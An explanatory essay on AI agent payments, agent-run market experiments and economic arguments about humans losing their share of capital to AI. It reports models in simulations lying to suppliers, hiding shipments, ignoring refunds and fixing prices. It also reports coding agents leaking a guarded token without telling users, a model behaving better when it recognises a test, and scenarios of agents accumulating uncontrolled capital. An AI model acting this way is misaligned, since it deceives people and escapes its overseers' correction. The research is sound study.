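Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. In another case, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallets' funder. A company that manages wallets for real customers could produce a similar pattern in its internal bookkeeping, so Ling and colleagues don't call it fraud. But counting it as trade between independent agents would be a mistake.

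The dollar totals shrink as well. The analyses below cover different dates or blockchains and remove suspicious payments differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Analysis | Coverage | Value before screening | Value after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
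| Visa, with the data company Artemis | All x402 payments tracked, May 2025 to April 2026 | Not stated | $15.0 million |

AI agents may account for little of even the screened totals, because ordinary scripts can also use x402 and leave the same record. Hodge looked for payers whose small payments varied in size, assuming that agents shop around while scripts repeat the same purchase. By this test, between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened value came from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in about sixteen months. The test would miss an agent that used the same service at the same price every day, so the true figure could be higher.

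At the other extreme, Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861, or 0.4% of the money they examined, to independent sales by services listed in x402's main public catalogue. Some of the rest probably went to genuine businesses that aren't listed there.

Growth has also been less steady than the cumulative count suggests. CryptoSlate reports that, excluding suspicious payments, monthly value peaked at $5.15 million in November 2025 and had fallen 77% by May 2026. But some signs of regular use have strengthened. Chainalysis found that the typical new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025. About 90% of the active wallets it studied received another deposit within 30 days.

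Those repeat deposits suggest that agents mostly spend their principals' money rather than their own earnings. The pattern of payments supports this. Ling and colleagues found that money flows almost entirely one way, from groups of paying wallets to a central address, and that the central addresses share hardly any customers. If agents were trading with one another, many would both buy and sell. The closed loops in the data are operators moving their own money around, so they are not the beginnings of a self-sustaining machine economy.

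Sign-up figures can mislead in a similar way. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon claimed about 1.5 million sign-ups, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the accounts. Its agents mostly posted messages and didn't trade. RentAHuman, a site that opened shortly afterwards, lets agents hire people for physical errands. Its sign-ups measure how many people want such work, which may be far more than get paid for it.

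### Buying for people

No public figures show what share of agents' payments goes toward something a person buys. Most x402 purchases are inputs, so any link to a human customer is indirect. For example, a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* describes a service that sales teams' agents pay automatically for leads (details of possible customers). That spending makes sense only if some of those possible customers eventually buy something.

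Personal agents are tied to people more directly, because they shop for their users. Meta released Muse in September 2026, and its app had about 2.8 million downloads in two weeks, according to an estimate in *OpenAI's Dots explained* in The Indian Express. OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, at the end of that month. Each Dot has a cloud computer and a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When it has no task, it looks for useful things to do, but in that mode it can only read, not send messages or control the browser.

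OpenAI extended its AI agent, Dots, to its $20-a-month subscribers on December 2. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), the company said the agents now ask less often for permission a user has already given but still check before important actions. How users and companies define "important" will affect how much household spending people still decide for themselves.

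Most shoppers still buy things themselves. The software company Salesforce estimated that AI would influence 21% of online sales worldwide during Cyber Week 2026, the period around Black Friday, or about $76 billion. But only 8% of the consumers it surveyed had ever let AI buy something for them, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026*. The 8% figure is more useful here because "influence" includes recommendations and Salesforce sells shopping agents to retailers.

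Retail data point the same way. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US shops from AI services rose 91% in a year and were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase. But Adobe counts people who click a link from an AI service and then shop on the retailer's site, so the figures don't measure purchases made by agents. The report also doesn't give AI's share of all visits or revenue, as Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* points out.

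Another analytics company, Quantum Metric, got the opposite result for the five days before Cyber Monday. According to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026), 3.0% of visits from AI services in Quantum Metric's data led to a purchase, compared with 3.8% of all visits, and automated shopping agents placed far fewer orders than people did. Different dates and samples may explain part of the disagreement, but neither set of figures shows agents doing much of the buying.

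Agents spend far less, by Hodge's estimates, than people do in ordinary online shopping. Americans spent $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday, peaking at about $17.5 million a minute. At that peak rate, they would take about three minutes to spend the $52.7 million in x402 payments that Hodge counted over sixteen months, before any screening. They would spend the $1.9 million in Hodge's highest estimate for agents in under seven seconds.

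This comparison leaves out purchases that Muse, Dots and similar agents make with ordinary cards. Retail statistics don't separate these from other purchases. Agents' card purchases could already be worth far more than all x402 payments. They would also be the most closely tied to people, since a user supplies the money and receives the goods.

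## What happens when AI agents trade with each other in experiments

Payment records can show what an agent bought, but not whether the purchase benefited the person who paid. Experiments can help because researchers know what each principal asked for and can rerun the same market with different agents. Since 2025, researchers have put agents in charge of shops, wallets, colleagues' belongings and simulated towns. The results bear on whether agents serve their principals, who gets the gains, whether agents accumulate wealth for themselves, and whether prices still reflect what people want.

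### Shops that agents run with real money

In Project Vend, a 2025 trial in Anthropic's office, an AI shopkeeper called Claudius ran a shop with a mini-fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). Claudius lost money and failed its principal by being too generous to customers. Because the trial had only one shop, it can't show how much of the failure was due to the model and how much to its tools.

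Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, later ran a small network of real vending machines. By August 2025, its seven machines had sold over $14,000 of goods, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Andon Labs had tried six language models, and the network had more than 500 users. The $14,000 is revenue, so it shows that people will buy from an agent but not that the agent can make a profit.

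Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a harder test, in which AI systems think up their own businesses and compete to earn the most in the real world. In early December 2026, eight of the businesses on its website had made 11 sales in total and lost $1,142. Same Day Funeral Programs had lost the most, $503, after making two sales. Agents that can't cover their costs can't accumulate anything for themselves or their owners, though new businesses often lose money at first.

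### A market in colleagues' belongings

Project Deal tested whether agents could represent both sides of a sale. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers on the company's Slack, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without checking with anyone. The employees then met and handed over the goods.

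Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants generally rated the deals as fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The agents had little information to work with, and one guessed its user's taste well but made a poor purchase, buying him the exact snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, but only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, which let Anthropic measure what a better agent was worth.

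| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The evidence that Opus got better prices and more deals is fairly solid, but agents chose whom to trade with, so better matches may explain part of the price advantage. A couple of dollars is a lot when the median item costs $12. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

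Someone who made 100 such purchases a year through the weaker agent would pay about $245 more. That money would go to other people, the sellers, so the result would be inequality rather than decoupling. It would contribute to decoupling only if the sellers' agents kept the money where no person could claim it.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. These people rated their deals as fair as people with stronger agents rated theirs. But of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, a test would usually fail to detect a real three-to-two preference for Opus, so some people may have noticed.

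Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly change what it sold. Nor did it significantly change what the agent earned or paid, once Anthropic adjusted for higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about model size and negotiating ability in 2025. Hadfield and Koh cite the same work as evidence of "large disparities" between models in getting good deals.

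Project Deal's participants were volunteers at an AI company who spent money the company gave them, and nobody was trying to trick their agents. Businesses would have more reason to exploit a weak agent, so the gap could be wider in ordinary markets.

### Money without instructions

An agent with a principal is supposed to make money, so a large balance doesn't show that it wants wealth for itself. A better test is to give agents money without telling them what to do with it. An independent developer did this with sixteen agents, eight running on Claude and eight on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each received 1,000 satoshis of real bitcoin, worth about $1 at a bitcoin price of $100,000.

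After 100 rounds, four agents had roughly doubled their money, two had lost everything, and the three richest held more than half of all the bitcoin. These figures come from Hayanan, a writer who checked the payment data and whose account appears in Marginal Revolution's *Solving for the equilibrium?*. Hayanan also found that one of the original study's headline claims did not hold up.

If all 16,000 satoshis were still in the market, three agents with over half of them would have averaged more than 2,667 each, well above double. So either "roughly doubled" is a loose description or some of the bitcoin had left the market.

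Hayanan writes that the agents discovered on their own how to exploit trusting partners. Unequal holdings alone don't show this, because if sixteen people kept betting on coin tosses, a few would also end up ahead and some would lose everything. Half the agents also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is far less capable than current ones.

In another small test, researchers offered eleven agents a $5 credit card to spend however they wished. Seven refused it, and three gave the money to charity. Agents may treat repeated payments among themselves as a game to win, but respond to a single gift by trying to be polite. If so, neither test shows that they have a stable desire for wealth.

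In Project Deal, an employee told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5. It chose nineteen ping-pong balls, which it described as exactly the kind of thing it would want. The employee had authorized the purchase and the balls stayed in Anthropic's office, so the case does not show that an agent that writes about its own wants will take money from its principal to satisfy them.

In a much larger trial, agents traded users' real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts, each funded by a user and managed by an agent, in a market for twelve joke cryptocurrencies. Over 21 days in February and March 2026, the system called its language model 7.5 million times, about 100 times a day per account. The trial shows that thousands of people will let agents trade their money at a pace they can't follow, but it doesn't test what agents would do with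 money of their own.

### A simulated year of selling drinks

Simulations can run for longer without risking anyone's savings. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. The model finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers can ask for refunds. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts.

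GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance in September 2026, at $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol reached $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached $9,235. Running GPT-6 Sol for the simulated year cost $104, and it earned more than 130 times that amount. If agents could do as well in real markets, they could easily pay to run more copies of themselves. The losses in *Make Me a Million-Bench* are a strong reason to doubt that they can yet.

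Some of the simulated profit also came from deception. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its old supplier's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the number.

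These agents served the fictional company that owned the machine at the expense of its suppliers and customers. The test rewards this more than real business would. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in one game, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money with no clear penalty. A real company that did this could lose customers or face legal action.

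### How agents fix prices

In a multi-agent version of the test, Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location and can email its rivals. In the July 2026 games, Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for a drink and then charged $2.14, according to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*. Rivals complained about Opus 5 to a simulated management team, which never intervened.

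Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the games, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 refunded its customers only $8.54. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won, so an agent could succeed without treating customers badly.

Successive Claude models have behaved quite differently:

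- Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in early 2026, according to Futurism.
- Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier models but also performed worse, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).
- Fable 5 was a step back towards the earlier misconduct, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).
- Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games.
- Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

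Collusion therefore seems to depend on how a developer trains its model, and is not inevitable when agents compete. But Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone, just as Opus 4.8 had done worse than its predecessors. If better-behaved agents regularly earn less, owners will have a reason to choose worse-behaved ones. GPT-6 Sol's record is some reassurance, because it won three of its four arena games without colluding.

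AI sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages. In Bertrand's standard model of price competition, two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until the price falls to their cost. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) summarises experiments by Han and colleagues in which sellers run by GPT-4 charged more than this even without communicating. When they could communicate, their prices came close to those of a cartel. In a related experiment by Lin and colleagues, agents that sold several products divided the markets among themselves without being told to collude.

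Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer also found that language-model sellers could settle on prices above the competitive level, and that seemingly harmless changes to their instructions could push prices higher. Hadfield and Koh also cite real-world evidence from the introduction of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations in 2017.

They describe two explanations for why simpler algorithms that learn by trial and error collude. An algorithm may not try enough low prices to discover that undercutting is profitable. Or a few unlucky results may teach it to avoid aggressive trading, and then it never gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. Language models may collude for different reasons, because they have already been trained on text about business and bargaining.

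The economist Tyler Cowen argues on Marginal Revolution that collusion between agents could be hard to stop by law, because merchants might neither understand nor intend it. He also expects the collusion to break down from time to time, which would make prices swing. The $2.14 drink is a small example of this.

A cartel of this kind hurts buyers but doesn't separate a market from people. If competition would have brought a drink down to $1.80, a $2.15 floor moves 35 cents from each buyer to the machine's owner. Collusion would matter more if an agent controlled the profits and no person could claim them, because it would then make the agent-controlled share grow faster.

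### Whether prices still reflect what people want

Hadfield and Koh hypothesize that if many agents make the same mistakes, prices could stop reflecting what people want. Laboratory markets can test part of this hypothesis because the experimenter decides what each trader wants and can calculate the best possible result.

In a double auction, buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices until two of them match. Take three buyers, who value an item at $10, $8 and $6, and three sellers, whose costs are $3, $5 and $7. The best outcome is for the $10 and $8 buyers to trade with the $3 and $5 sellers, at a price between $6 and $7. Those buyers value the two items at $18 in total and the sellers' costs total $8, so the total gain is $10. If the $6 buyer buys the $3 seller's item early on and everyone else still trades, the total gain is only $9, because including the $6 buyer and the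 $7 seller adds $6 of value but $7 of cost.

In classic market experiments, people usually get close to the best outcome after a few rounds. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments with language models in place of people. Prices approached the best level more slowly than with people, or never reached it, and the agents captured less of the possible gain than human traders did. When agents stopped haggling and accepted a deal, their written reasoning tended to shift from strategy to urgency.

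This is evidence that agents can distort prices even when they know exactly what their principals want. In real shopping they would have to guess, which could make the distortion worse. But behaviour varied a lot between models, so the result may not hold for every future system.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market released in 2025, comes closer to everyday shopping. Customers' agents look for businesses that meet a request, such as a restaurant with a particular dish, and the businesses' agents reply with offers. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool returned the right businesses, but they did worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

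The hypothesis requires this kind of shared mistake. Restaurants would still compete on food if only one shopper in a thousand always took the first offer, but if most shoppers' agents did, restaurants would spend money on replying a tenth of a second sooner, and diners would be no better off.

Other simulations remove human customers almost entirely. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulated town based on the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. For up to 26 simulated weeks, the agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. A twelvefold rise in tourist demand increased business revenue 4.62 times, but the extra income did not circulate through the rest of the town.

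The researchers also gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents. After 311 simulation steps, 96.7% of that money was unspent. People usually spend much more of a windfall. A machine economy without human buyers would need its members to keep spending, so this result is evidence against such an economy. The evidence is weak, however, because switching to a different language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured.

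Agents can also fail to sustain themselves. Fortune (2026) describes simulated societies that ran for up to 15 days, each with agents based on a different model. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 simulated crimes. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two, but their society ended after seven days because they neglected their own survival. These were small models, and more capable ones might do better.

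A market with no human traders can still serve people. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a Harvard project, the *Economy of Minds*, in which agents bid virtual money for the right to work on the next step of a problem. Together they solve harder problems than any of them could alone. People choose the problems and use the answers, so the trade between agents is a way of organising work.

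### Agents that give away secrets

Agents can trade away what they are supposed to protect. The consultancy AE Studio asked nine coding agents to fix a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token, a kind of password. Another 24 agents on a forum had the solution but demanded the token and asked the coding agents to run an unknown program. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that the coding agents gave up the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the program in 24%. On ordinary forums, the figures were 2% and 0%.

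Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the token told their users without being asked, although all 43 admitted it when questioned. Users who don't know about a bad deal can't correct it. Cheaper models leaked the token more often, while GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request for it in 50 trials. People who can afford only weak agents may lose secrets as well as money.

### When agents recognise a test

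A simulation is less useful if the agents detect that they are in one. When Claude Fable 5.2 took Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026, it recognised the test and recalled details from the research paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth.

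This suspicion may also hide bad behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The result is tentative and covers a single task. If it holds more widely, good conduct in a simulated market will be poor evidence of how agents would behave in a real one.

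### An experiment that would test decoupling

None of these experiments tests decoupling, because each holds fixed the things that decoupling would change. People supply the money, choose the goods or the goal, and can end the trial. An agent that does well in Vending-Bench can't use its profits to run more copies of itself, and nobody measures whether its owner could get the money back.

A proper test would let these things vary. Researchers could set up 40 separate markets, each with 50 people and 50 agents, and run them for a year. The agents would sell services such as translation and travel planning to the people and to each other, and would pay the normal price for computing. In 20 randomly chosen markets, the agents would have to pay all their profits to the people every month. In the other 20, they could keep the profits and spend them on more copies of themselves.

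After six months, the researchers would halve people's spending money in half of each group. They would also ask the agents in every market to supply something new, such as audio descriptions for blind users. To assess how far each market had separated from its people, they would measure the share of value added that people could claim, how much output fell after people cut their spending, and how long the agents took to meet the request.

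If output also fell by about half, the agents would still depend on human buyers. If it fell by only 5% where agents kept their profits, and they ignored the request, the agents in those markets would have started trading for their own benefit. The researchers would have to wait for the agents' savings to run down before drawing that conclusion, since savings could keep trade going for a while.

Even this experiment couldn't test whether machines could sustain an economy alone, because its agents would rent chips and buy electricity that people had helped to produce. Adding simulated mines and chip factories wouldn't settle the question, because the simulation would have to assume whether machines could run them without people. The experiment also couldn't show people losing control permanently, because no responsible researcher would run it without a way to switch it off.

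## Whether people's share would shrink, and whether that would harm them

The argument for decoupling combines two claims, that AI systems would control a growing share of capital and that people would suffer as a result. Either could be true without the other. People could get richer while their share fell, if the economy grew fast enough. Most people could also go hungry while humans owned all the machines, if the owners were few.

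### Two economies side by side

In the dual economy that Growiec and colleagues describe, AI systems come to direct the income from AI services. Managers might hand over this authority to win market share, or AI systems might take it by force. The AI systems still respect people's ownership of buildings, robots and chips, so nobody loses what they already have. People and AI systems both keep accumulating capital, but the fraction controlled by AI systems rises towards 100%. Output grows faster than before, and AI systems capture all of the extra growth.

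Growiec and colleagues expect the human share to dwindle because AI's cognitive work would vastly outgrow what people can do. They don't calculate how long this would take, because their framework doesn't specify how much people or AI systems save.

They also find that inequality among people might rise at first and then fall again. Wages are spread fairly evenly because each person has one brain, but capital is concentrated. They cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If AI systems took most of the income from capital, people would depend more on wages, and their incomes would be more equal.

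Suppose ten people each earn $50,000 in wages, and one of them also receives $450,000 from capital. That person has ten times as much income as each of the others. If AI systems then collect two-thirds of the capital income, the ratio falls to four, although the other nine earn no more than before.

This result holds only if the human economy stays fairly stagnant, as Growiec and colleagues assume. If the owner's capital income doubled to $900,000 while wages stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 19, regardless of the AI economy's size.

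### How fast the share could shrink

A simple example supplies the missing dates. People start with 100 units of capital and AI agents with 1. Both earn 20% a year. People spend 15 points of that and reinvest 5, while agents reinvest everything. The two holdings are equal after t years, where

100 × 1.05^t = 1.20^t

The solution is t = ln 100 ÷ ln(1.20/1.05), or about 34.5 years.

| Year | People's capital | Agents' capital | People's share |
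|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 265 | 38 | 87% |
| 34.5 | 538 | 538 | 50% |
| 40 | 704 | 1,470 | 32% |
| 60 | 1,868 | 56,348 | 3% |

The ratio of people's capital to agents' falls by an eighth every year. For the first twenty years, agents hold so little that this barely affects people's share, so someone watching the share would see little to worry about.

People also get much richer. When the holdings are equal, people have more than five times their starting capital. Their yearly spending rises from 15 units to about 280 by year 60, when their share is only 3%. Unless the things they need become much more expensive, they live far better than before.

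A return of 20% is high by present standards. But Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that full automation could push economic growth towards the 20–30% a year at which computing power has historically accumulated. They assume that energy doesn't become a bottleneck. If it did, and returns fell to 4% while people still spent three-quarters of what they earned, the holdings would take about 157 years to become equal.

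### What the example takes for granted

The result is sensitive to what each side earns and spends. In every row below, people start with 100 units and agents with 1.

| Case | People's growth | Agents' growth | Years until equal | Growth in people's capital by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 20% | 34.5 | 5.4 times |
| People spend 10 points instead of 15 | 10% | 20% | 53 | 155 times |
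| People earn only 6% and spend 5 points | 1% | 20% | 27 | 1.3 times |
| Agents spend half their return | 5% | 10% | 99 | 125 times |
| Agents spend as much as people do | 5% | 5% | Never | – |

People would be much worse off if they couldn't invest in whatever was growing fastest. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that they likely couldn't. In the Industrial Revolution, most growth came from new firms in new industries, and an investor who held a bit of every established business would have missed it. An index fund today has the same weakness because it can't buy shares in unlisted start-ups.

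The essay also explains how independent agents could build up capital without stealing any. Suppose a landowner rents a site to an agent for $1 million a year, and the agent makes $1.4 million from it after its other costs. The landowner would have charged more if they had known, but new industries are hard to value from outside, so the agent keeps $400,000. If 1% of capital passed to newcomers this way in each round of investment, the original owners' share would halve after 69 rounds.

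One commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replied that people would probably keep most of the capital if they had competitive AI systems that reliably served their interests. Those systems would be as good as any independent agent at judging what a site was worth or finding the next industry. This is a strong reply, but it assumes that developers find a way to make AI systems serve their users faithfully without making them less competitive.

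The example assumes that agents save everything, but agents would still catch up with people if only some of them did. In the small tests that gave agents money of their own, some refused it or donated it to charity, which casts some doubt on the assumption. Even if only a tenth of the agents' initial capital belonged to savers, those savers alone would catch up with people about 17 years later than in the original example.

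The same is true of people. Suppose that 1 of the people's 100 units belongs to a few owners who reinvest almost everything, as very rich people can. By year 60, those owners hold as much as all the agents. The human share is then about 51% instead of 3%, but the other people hold less than 2% of the total. In the original example, people lose ground as a group only because they are all assumed to have the same spending habits.

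The assumption that the agents belong to nobody matters most. If a shareholder can claim an agent's profits, its growing capital is part of people's wealth, and the human share doesn't shrink. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, questions why competition would produce ownerless agents, since an owner can compete by letting an AI system make as much money as possible without oversight and still keep the money.

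*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* agrees that there is little direct economic incentive to build independent agents. It predicts that they will come from mistakes, hostile people, or a gradual increase in autonomy. Firms would have a reason to grant that autonomy, since an agent that can pursue a plan for years is more useful than one that needs new instructions every day. They would have much less reason to let agents keep the profits. The share that agents control could therefore grow, but this would require a failure of control that ordinary competition does not guarantee.

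### The case that a smaller share would do no harm

Even if the human share shrank, people might gain. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* compares the possible speed-up in growth to a new Industrial Revolution. On that comparison, people in 2100 would see 2025 as people in 1975 saw 1800, when most lives were short, poor and full of hard work. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people could also gain from trading with AI systems.

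The history of European aristocrats is encouraging because it suggests that a group can lose its dominance and still live comfortably. Aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution, then lost their dominance to industrialists within a century or two. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* uses this history as a warning about power, but readers pointed out that many of the nobles' heirs are still very rich.

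Other readers objected that this counts only the survivors, and pointed to the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty. One quoted an estimate of 3–4 million nobles in eighteenth-century Europe, far more than belonged to the families whose fortunes are well known today. Nobody in the discussion gave figures for what became of the rest.

The comparison also overstates people's prospects in an AI economy. Some aristocrats became industrialists. Aristocrats could also live off their land without being useful to anyone, as long as courts protected their estates. Revolutions and land reforms ended that in several countries. The aristocrats' example therefore supports the hopeful case mainly for people who own something that the law continues to protect.

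### Comparative advantage and the price of an hour's work

People with only their labour to sell need a different reason for hope, and economists usually offer *comparative advantage*. This is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in how much of one job they give up to do another.

Suppose an AI agent can translate 1,000 pages or check 200 invoices in an hour, and a person can translate 5 pages or check 4 invoices. The agent gives up 5 pages of translation for each invoice it checks, but the person gives up only 1.25. Both gain if the person checks invoices, the agent translates, and they trade at a price between 1.25 and 5 pages per invoice.

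In an interview with Pethokoukis (2022), *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek accepts this reasoning but says the theory predicts that exchange brings gains, not that its terms will give people enough to live on.

If an agent costs $2 an hour to run and can check 200 invoices or translate 1,000 pages in that time, each invoice costs 1 cent and each page 0.2 cents. Nobody will pay a person more than that for the same work, so a person who can check four invoices or translate five pages an hour earns 4 cents an hour from invoices or 1 cent from translation. Choosing invoices quadruples the person's pay, as the theory predicts, but they still earn only 32 cents in an eight-hour day.

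Pay is low because agents are easy to copy. If only one agent existed, customers would pay people well for any work that freed it to translate. But when firms can run another copy for $2 an hour, they have no reason to pay a person more than the copy would cost for the same work. Korinek (2021) makes the general point that where AI machines can replace workers, the cost of using the machines sets the wage, which may be too low to survive on.

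The rule doesn't cover jobs in which customers want a human, such as a priest or a live musician. But those jobs depend on customers with money, and most now get their money from wages. Korinek also told Pethokoukis that poor countries are more exposed than rich ones, because labour is the main thing they can sell to the rest of the world.

*Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, predicts that capital would earn all the income and that people who owned capital would become very wealthy. The fivefold gain in the growth example is an average, so it could hide a split between these owners and households with no capital, which would gain nothing from a 20% return.

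That split could also last. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that AI would give everyone equally good investment advice and so the same rate of return. Someone with $1 million would then stay a hundred times as rich as someone with $10,000, if both saved the same fraction of what they earned. People could no longer catch up by starting a business, because AI would be better at that than they are.

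### Bidding for land and energy

Tiny wages would matter less if everything people needed became equally cheap. Much of it might, because machines could make clothes, furniture and medicines at very low cost. But robots can't produce more land. In his 2021 slides, Korinek names land and energy as the main scarce factors in the long run, and predicts that their owners would collect the gains from higher productivity.

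This argument goes back to Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. Once machines can do people's work, something other than labor must limit growth. If land is the limit, people's real wages fall as humans and machines compete for it, and landowners absorb the gains, according to the summary *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*. The Darden School of Business describes Korinek's extreme version, in which superintelligent machines or enhanced humans command so many resources that most ordinary people fall below subsistence. This case lies in the region of Korinek's absorption frontier where more machines mean fewer people.

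People could become richer in money and still go hungry. On a small island, for example, a few families own all 1,000 hectares and rent them out each year to the highest bidders. The other residents need 400 hectares to grow their food and can't import any. At first they are the only bidders, and they rent the whole island for $4 million, or $4,000 a hectare.

A generation later, the residents can spend $20 million a year on land, five times as much as before. But AI agents now bid $80 million for sites for solar panels and data centres. The total of $100 million pushes the rent up to $100,000 a hectare. The residents can afford only 200 hectares, half of what they need.

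The tenants are ruined because land is scarce and someone else owns it. If the residents owned the island, they could farm 400 hectares themselves and rent the other 600 to the agents for the full $80 million. The agents would be just as rich as before, but the residents would be well fed and far richer.

Kulveit and colleagues also foresee AI systems outbidding people for resources, and add that some goods could be abundant at the same time. People might have unlimited films and virtual worlds but struggle to pay for a warm flat.

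There are reasons to think that this competition for resources would build slowly or not at all:

- Better farming could offset higher rents. If crop yields on the island doubled, 200 hectares would be enough.
- Energy supply can grow, even if land can't. An AI economy might also put some of its equipment in space.
- Natural resources earn less than 5% of total income, a share that has historically been fairly flat, according to work by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that Growiec and colleagues cite.

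The last point is evidence about the past, when economies needed workers as well as resources and workers could claim most of the income. Resource prices could still rise after full automation, but this evidence suggests that they would start from a low level and take time to rise.

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that markets would stop making things for people once people accounted for only a small share of spending. This is less convincing, because a bakery with $1 million of sales can stay open even if agents elsewhere spend $1 billion on chips. It closes only if its customers spend less or its rent, power and flour become too expensive. The danger therefore depends on how scarce resources are and how much money people have, rather than on their share of spending in itself.

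### Whether the law would still protect people

Owning the island would help its residents only as long as courts and police enforced their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states would keep protecting people they no longer needed as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Even authoritarian governments have invested in schools because they needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this investment helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

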